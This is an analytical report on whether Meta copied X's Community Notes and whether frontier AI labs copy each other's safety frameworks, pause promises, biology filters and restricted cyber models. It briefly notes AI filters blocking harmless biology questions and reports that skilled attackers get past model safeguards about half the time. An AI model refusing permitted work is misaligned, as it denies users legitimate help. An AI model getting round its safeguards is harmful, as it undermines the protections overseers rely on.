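Bridging makes it harder for one side to take over the system, but it can also suppress an accurate note that one side doesn't want to believe. The Oversight Board adds that a single scale may misrepresent a country where religion, language and ethnicity divide people in different ways. Members of a majority who disagree about politics could then agree on a misleading note about a minority.

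### What Meta took and what it left out

Meta copied the core of X's system for rating notes. NBC Miami reported in March 2025 that Meta would start with X's open-source algorithm and modify it over time. Contributors rate proposed notes and choose reasons for their ratings, and Meta publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful.

The copy is stronger than Meta's old system in its coverage of politicians. Meta did not allow its fact-checkers to flag false posts by politicians. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors can write notes on most public posts, including those by politicians and Meta's own executives.

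However, Meta dropped the penalties. A post that fact-checkers had rated false could lose visibility, but a post with a note can spread as far as before, according to Xataka On's *Meta Has Started to Shut Down Its Independent Fact-Checking Program*. The penalties were part of Meta's own programme, so Meta removed a protection it had originated while copying a rival's. It could have introduced notes and still reduced the spread of posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

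Meta also hasn't matched X's openness. X lets anyone download its notes and ratings, so outsiders can check its algorithm, which is why so much of the research is about X. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release similar data, but *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that by November 2026 Meta was publishing only a page with links to about 40 recent notes.

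Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) says the company still removes false information likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Community notes mainly replace the milder treatment of false posts that don't meet the standard for removal.

YouTube and TikTok built their own versions. In June 2024, YouTube began a small American test in which invited users wrote notes and outside evaluators helped rate them. TikTok launched a similar feature called Footnotes in July 2025, which also used agreement between people with different opinions, but it kept its professional fact-checkers. Meta therefore didn't have to end fact-checking to adopt notes.

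### Speed, coverage and effect

Research on X suggests that notes work fairly well on the posts that get them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites tests by the company in which people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading tweet. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) describes field studies in which notes reduced reposting on both sides of the political spectrum.

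The main problem with community notes is delay. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, though, the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) measured how quickly users responded to 1,841 misleading posts. The median time to the first corrective comment from an ordinary user was 0.1 hours (about six minutes), compared with 9.7 hours for someone to write a Community Note, which then still needed ratings. Platforms could therefore use these comments as an early warning.

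*The Synthetic Media Shift* cites research finding that only about 11.5% of proposed notes on X reach the agreement needed to appear, and that the most active tenth of contributors produce roughly 58% of notes. Delay and low coverage matter most in an emergency. The think tank Demos found that notes were largely invisible during Britain's riots in the summer of 2024 and failed to limit the false claims behind the violence, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

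Meta's programme is newer than X's and seems to cover less of what professional fact-checkers consider important. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York.

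Meta replied that it was labelling twice as many posts a day as the old American programme had, and that its system needed time to develop. Both sets of figures can be true, because volunteers may choose different posts than AFP does and may spend time on trivial ones. In the month before the November 2026 midterm elections, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 published notes and used an AI model to sort them by topic. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

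Meta's totals don't settle the question. By September 2026, its Community Notes program had more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States and over 50,000 published notes. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. Contributors might lose interest if their notes rarely appear. Meta also said that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July, but that figure doesn't show whether they saw it before sharing the post.

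Notes may not stop the users they correct from posting misleading content again, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear drop in such posts after a correction. Notes could still help other readers.

### A weaker protection or a fairer one

Zuckerberg justified the change by saying that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check as well as how to rate them, and a company that hides posts on the advice of a small group of professionals needs to be able to explain who chose them. A note that people on both sides find helpful may be more persuasive than a fact-check with the same wording.

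In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tested part of the argument that fact-checkers are biased. Of the posts that Community Notes marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats, and X did not have enough extra Republican users to explain the gap. A similar gap in professional fact-checks would therefore not prove that the fact-checkers were biased, though they could still be biased in particular cases or in which misleading posts they chose to check.

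Opponents of the change are more worried about the posts that get no note. Angie Holan, who directs an international network of fact-checkers, told Mantzarlis that the system can appear to correct falsehoods while leaving the most polarising claims unanswered. EFCSN (2026), a European fact-checking network, asked Meta to combine the two systems. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in this, since Meta pays many of them, but the low coverage on Instagram supports their concern.

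The evidence doesn't show that every American user is worse protected. Notes can correct politicians, which fact-checkers couldn't, and Meta probably labels more posts now. But the new system looks weaker against viral false claims that fact-checkers would have caught, because those claims are less likely to be labeled and a label no longer reduces their reach. Nobody outside Meta has the data to compare the total effect of the two systems.

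In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it aims to eventually end fact-checking too. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board objected because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. If Meta stops paying for that work, volunteers who write notes for Meta and X may have fewer reliable articles to cite.

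## Whether frontier labs copy each other's safety policies

Social media companies tightened their content rules for about a decade, then began to relax them. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have done something similar with their safety policies in under three years. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by December 2025. By the summer of 2026, four leading labs had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

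Labs name these policies differently, but the general term is a frontier safety framework. In it, a lab lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them.

### From one policy to twelve

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
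| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more join later |
| By December 2025 | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia have published theirs |

Anthropic says its example led to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, but the dates support this claim better for OpenAI. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic's, which was long enough to write one in response, though OpenAI may have started earlier. Google DeepMind published its first version eight months after Anthropic's, in the same month as the Seoul summit.

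In a footnote, the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the documents that informed it, along with a British government paper and work by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, before any lab had one. The labs' policies may therefore resemble each other partly because the labs took advice from the same people, which is closer to DiMaggio and Powell's professional route than to copying a competitor.

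Google DeepMind and Anthropic used similar yardsticks for AI that speeds up AI research, which looks more like copying. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described a dangerous model as one that could speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had a threshold for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Two labs could easily share this worry, but they are less likely to choose almost the same yardstick by chance. The resemblance doesn't establish who copied whom, and both could have taken the idea from somebody else.

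### What the policies have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model's trained parameters | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
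| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised some oversight and a way to update its policy, which are fairly weak commitments. Fewer set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. METR checked only whether each element was present, so a vague promise to halt counts as much as a firm one.

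*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A hypothetical company that copied the best policy on every criterion would score 54%.

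If labs regularly adopted each other's best ideas, their scores would be much closer to the imaginary company's 54%. The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and the imaginary company's was 75%. Appointing a senior risk officer or commissioning an audit takes no scientific breakthrough, and banks have done both for years. Yet only Anthropic described such an officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits. The labs seem to have copied the outline of a safety policy and left out most of the stricter parts.

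Some of the best promises came from companies outside the leading group. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for external audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out. Stelling and colleagues scored written policies rather than conduct, so a lab with a thin policy could still have careful staff.

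Even where policies cover the same danger, they can require different things of the same model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on hacking. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is expected to cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's 2025 policy left its hacking threshold undecided, and the 2026 version dropped the category.

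### The Seoul pledge and the laws that followed

Nine of the twelve companies published their policies after the Seoul pledge, so they may have been keeping a promise to governments rather than copying Anthropic. But the pledge doesn't fully explain why companies publish these policies, because eight of its 20 signatories had published no such policy when METR compiled its list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six of them, including the French company Mistral. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind. The signatories had also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but three of the twelve published policies contain no thresholds for dangerous abilities.

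Laws now require much of what the pledge asked for. In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice that AI companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

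These laws came too late to explain the first policies, but they make later similarities poor evidence of copying, because the labs were responding to the same legislators. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the labs' voluntary safety policies served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. (Both work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, but were giving their own views.) So Anthropic's example probably reached some companies through legislators, as Anthropic had hoped. The drawback is that California can fine a company for breaking its own published policy, which gives the company a reason to promise less or to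 word its promises vaguely.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several labs have written competitor clauses into their safety policies, which make their safeguards depend on what other labs do. The usual justification is "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that already posed by other models.

Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and a terrorist who can use either has a 10% chance of making a weapon. If only one lab adds safeguards, he uses the other model and his chance is still 10%, so while neither has safeguards, each lab can truthfully claim that adding its own would change nothing. If both add them, his chance falls to 1%.

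Anthropic had such a clause first. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened the clause to cover any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind did so in September 2025.

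| Lab | Date of version | How rivals' conduct can change its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | It may treat a release as less risky if similar public models have few safeguards, and may accept security that matches that of similar models |
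| Anthropic | July 2026 | It promises to delay or improve its safeguards in certain cases, depending on its lead and on rivals' safeguards |

OpenAI's wording here comes from a news report, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Under a related rule at Meta, a model crosses the company's threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it wouldn't cross if a rival's model already made that scenario possible.

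Google DeepMind's security rule could cause trouble if every lab adopted it, because a lab that only has to match the others would pass even if they all had poor security. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards under such rules, it also lowers the baseline for the rest. They cite an opposing argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful lab at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

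### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. In February 2026 it removed that commitment and explained why.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the difficulty a collective action problem. The danger depends on every developer, so a careful lab that stops alone doesn't make the world safe. The labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected that a rival might overtake it by cutting corners, not because one already had.

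Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons, and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop hackers working for a government, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it will try to meet but doesn't treat as binding.

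An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct changes what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
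| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" sets a very high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if better hardware and methods normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would produce two years' progress in one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

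The first two promises apply when a delay would set Anthropic back relatively little, either because it is well ahead or because its rivals are being careful too. Neither applies in a close race with one reckless competitor, since the second requires every relevant rival to be safe. The AI race model predicts the least caution in that same situation. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

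The third promise is an unusually explicit commitment to copy a competitor's protection. It could start a modest race to the top, but its condition about cost lets Anthropic leave out expensive protections, the same kind that companies dropped when they copied each other's social media and ride-hailing products. The promise also requires strong evidence of what a rival has done, so it won't lead Anthropic to copy safeguards that a rival keeps secret.

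### One dangerous model under the old and new rules

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, and that this ability crosses the relevant threshold in both the company's 2025 and 2026 policies. The company needs nine more months to build the security that would protect the model from government hackers. The model can't do the company's research, so it isn't "highly capable".

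| Rivals | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is close to such a model | Anthropic waits nine months | Anthropic can release it with its existing type of safeguards, extended to the new danger, and must explain why the benefits justify the risk |
| A rival is about to release one with weak security | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must admit the overall danger and press the US government to act | Anthropic can release it, and its board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report if the decision depends heavily on comparison with rivals |
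| A rival already has the stronger security, at a cost Anthropic could match | Anthropic waits until its own is ready | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but can release the model first |

In the second case the two policies have much the same result, since the old competitor clause would also have let Anthropic go ahead. The new policy arguably adds a check, because the board and the trust have to approve the reasoning.

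The first case, where Anthropic has no close rival, is harder to defend. Anthropic could wait without letting a careless lab take the lead, but its promise to delay when it is ahead covers only "highly capable" models. It might still choose to wait, and having to explain itself publicly could make a reckless release embarrassing.

### Whether an unreliable promise was worth keeping

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which in its own view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause to escape it, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and openly explain why, which was the option they preferred.

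Williams and Freund's argument depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which they already thought unlikely. Someone who thought the promise had even a modest chance of working should judge its loss more harshly. Williams and Freund accept that a pause would have been a strong public signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway won't have that effect. They also report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic, which had let those people believe the old promise was firmer than it was.

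The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to introduce very expensive safeguards or stop work. The risk reports partly separate the question of whether a model is dangerous from the question of what to do about it, so Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without triggering a pause. Williams and Freund also liked that the reports cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. They said no other frontier lab explained such decisions in a structured way.

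But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the oversight trust asks for one (a power Anthropic added in April 2026). Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, because regulation is the obvious solution.

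### Weaker pause promises at four labs

Companies other than Anthropic also retreated. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas and came from published documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts decided how to weigh the indicators within each area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

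| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. Some had made the promises depend on what competitors did. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's earlier commitments had been stronger than most, and its framework still had the best grade in the index.

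Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. The grades depend on judgements like these, but the main finding about pause promises is easier to check by comparing old and new versions of a policy.

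In 2025, Stelling and colleagues examined changes to two companies' safety policies and found weakening that had little to do with pausing. xAI changed many statements of what it "would" do into what it "may" do, and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils that oversaw safety decisions with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were responding to rivals, correcting mistakes or simplifying the documents.

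### Whether one lab's retreat caused another's

The order of events suggests that competitor clauses might have spread by copying. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one six months later, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Each lab had time to read the previous one's policy. But all three were competing with each other and would have had similar worries about falling behind. The labs' stated reasons concern what rivals might release, rather than the contents of rivals' policies.

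Anthropic's 2026 change can't have caused all the weakening the institute criticised, because OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's competitor clauses are older. It could still have made later changes easier to defend. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering more transparency in return.

Two months after Anthropic's change, Google DeepMind partly tightened its own safety policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reports that it raised the security standard for models that people could misuse and introduced thresholds for less extreme dangers. The new version kept its competitor clause, and its new section on governance was thin. This isn't what we would expect if Anthropic's retreat had led other labs to weaken their policies, but two months may be too short for a large company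 to rewrite a policy in response.

The evidence that labs learn from each other's policies is reasonably good, especially for Google DeepMind. The evidence that any lab weakened its policy because another had done so is mostly based on timing. The labs' stated motives suggest fear of rivals' future behaviour more than imitation.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A few months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's policy. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter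 security requirements, and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions during training and testing.

In a later post, OpenAI confirmed that the pause had included training. After a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it stopped certain training for two weeks, including some for Astra, which was not one of the models involved. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. The pause was partial, and smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls.

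Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks. OpenAI attributed the decision to its policy and test results, and gave no sign of copying a competitor. The incident probably also put it under pressure to act, so the policy may not be the only reason. But OpenAI had a clear written threshold it could cite, which suggests that these policies can affect what a lab does even when its rivals are still racing.

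Anthropic didn't follow with a pause. A week later, it said its most capable models wouldn't require one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One leading lab can therefore pause without its closest rival feeling obliged to do the same. Anthropic wasn't necessarily careless, since the two labs had different models and may have faced different dangers.

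Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards might not have applied here anyway. It covers only the policy's priority risks, and hacking is no longer a category in the policy.

### Promises the labs made together

If a lab fears falling behind when it acts alone, the natural solution is for the labs to act together. Their leaders had begun to discuss this by mid-2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute noted that they attached many conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time and on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. None of the labs offered to go first or explained what would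 start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

Amodei's call in September for slower development had the same weakness, because each lab could agree with it and still wait for the others to stop.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

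Audits are a sensible place to start, because they were one of the areas where most labs' promises fell furthest short of what the best labs did. They could also make a joint promise easier to keep. In the voice-chat example, Lantern can punish Harbor for dropping its check only if it finds out, and an auditor might help it do so, depending on what the auditor examines and how much it publishes. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

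Anthropic recommends that third parties judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, ideally under national regulation that countries try to keep consistent. Until such regulation exists, it suggests that standards organisations and auditors could judge them through voluntary arrangements. The labs would then no longer be the only judges of whether a rival's safeguards were good enough to require a response.

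A standards body would need a way to compare policies that measure different things. Anterola and colleagues propose converting thresholds for misuse into expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks a year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $225 million, an increase of $125 million. The standards body could set the same limit on that increase for every lab, and any lab could choose a stricter one.

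The method works better for some dangers than others. Anterola and colleagues produced rough figures for hacking, though they estimated many of the inputs themselves. They found too little evidence to set a defensible limit for biological weapons. They had more success with automated AI research, where they used the pace of AI progress instead of expected harm and found a minimum threshold that covers the wording of all three leading labs.

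## Whether safeguards on AI models spread

How strict or vague a lab's safety policy is doesn't reliably show how well the lab protects its models. Four protections give more direct evidence of what labs do: filters that block help with biological weapons, restricted access to models that are good at hacking, system cards (the documents in which labs report a model's tests, risks and safeguards), and protections for teenagers who use chatbots.

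Labs seldom copy a whole product as openly as Instagram copied Stories, so a safeguard counts here as "carried" if a lab had it in place when it launched a comparable model, and as "added later" if the lab introduced it after the launch.

### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its chief scientist said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in testing, the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than its predecessors. Anthropic also found it clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tasks. These results did not prove that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic said the safeguards were a precaution because it could no longer rule that out.

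The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations as they happen and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic exempts some users from this classifier, and also runs more powerful ones afterwards to look for attempts to get around it.

The classifier backs up the model's own training to refuse. If a trick fools each of them one time in ten, and their failures are independent, it should get past both one time in a hundred. But a trick that fools one may well fool the other, so the gain is probably smaller. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past AI models' safeguards about half the time.

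| Lab | When stricter biological safeguards appeared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | First full set |
| OpenAI | July 2025, with ChatGPT agent | Carried |
| Google DeepMind | August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Carried |
| xAI | August 2025, in a document about Grok 4, which had launched in July | Added later, or only disclosed later |
| Meta | April 2026, with Muse Spark | Added later |

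Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three labs to act, all within about ten weeks, but this timing doesn't show that they copied one another. OpenAI had already put a monitor for biological and chemical requests on two models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic's announcement. Such systems also take months to build, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind must have started before they saw what Anthropic did.

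Bengio and colleagues give a simpler explanation. All three labs added safeguards because they could no longer rule out, from their own tests, that their models might help someone create a biological weapon. The models had become similarly capable at about the same time, and each lab already had a written policy for that situation. The idea of such a policy may have spread between labs, but the timing of the filters seems to have a common cause.

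Meta's delay has a more practical explanation. It used to release its leading models for anyone to download, and filters on Meta's servers don't work on a model running on someone else's computer. Meta kept Muse Spark on its own servers, where it could apply filters.

Anthropic has since loosened its own filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests blocked on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, but it still kept work in fields such as virology and toxicology off limits.

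Blocking 85% fewer requests could reduce protection by less than 85%, or not at all. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A replacement that blocks only 150 of the 1,000 could still stop all 10 dangerous requests, or it could let 5 of them through. Only figures for missed dangerous requests would show which happened.

Customers probably influenced the change. When Anthropic released the next version in September, it said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that it was responding to complaints about safeguards as well as price. Websites that competed for users probably had weak password rules for the same reason. A filter that annoys biologists can lose a lab business even if every rival has one, since biologists may choose the lab whose filter annoys them least.

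### Restricting models that can hack

Hacking is harder to filter than biological weapons because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Someone who writes "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) used this example to explain why the company would start checking who its users were. People who verified their identity would run into fewer restrictions, and selected security teams could apply for a more permissive model.

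OpenAI launched the programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" threshold for hacking in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions anyway.

Anthropic went further in April. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. (OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it held back the full version of a language model called GPT-2 for nine months.)

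| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI begins its trusted access programme |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, to vetted defenders |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| 7 May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
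| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations |
| 12 November | News reports say OpenAI is limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers |

OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's decision to withhold a whole model. About 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also thought its existing safeguards were good enough for a broad release of its current models, and expected versions of those safeguards to work for the next models.

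The release of GPT-5.5 tested that opinion. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the model had been public for two weeks by 7 May. Security tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Two labs with similarly capable models had therefore made opposite decisions about releasing them within a few weeks of each other.

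Anthropic then released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic sent Fable 5 users' questions on risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

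Rivalry could explain the reversal, because once the public could use GPT-5.5, withholding a similar model protected people less and cost Anthropic sales. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models widely once it had better safeguards, and that it would first try the safeguards on a less dangerous model. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted this plan at the time, thought the risks were credible and the delay was reasonable. In June Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had made the safeguards overcautious so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Rivalry and the April plan could each explain the reversal, and both may have contributed.

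Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that US government directives had also led Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models.

By November the two labs had much the same arrangement, a filtered model for everyone and a permissive one for approved users. OpenAI can't have taken the idea from Mythos Preview, because its programme was two months older and the week between 7 and 14 April was too short to retrain a model. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI, since it began with a short list of partners and only later let organisations apply through verification programmes for security and life sciences, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But any lab selling a filtered model to security professionals would hear the same complaints and might think of the same solution.

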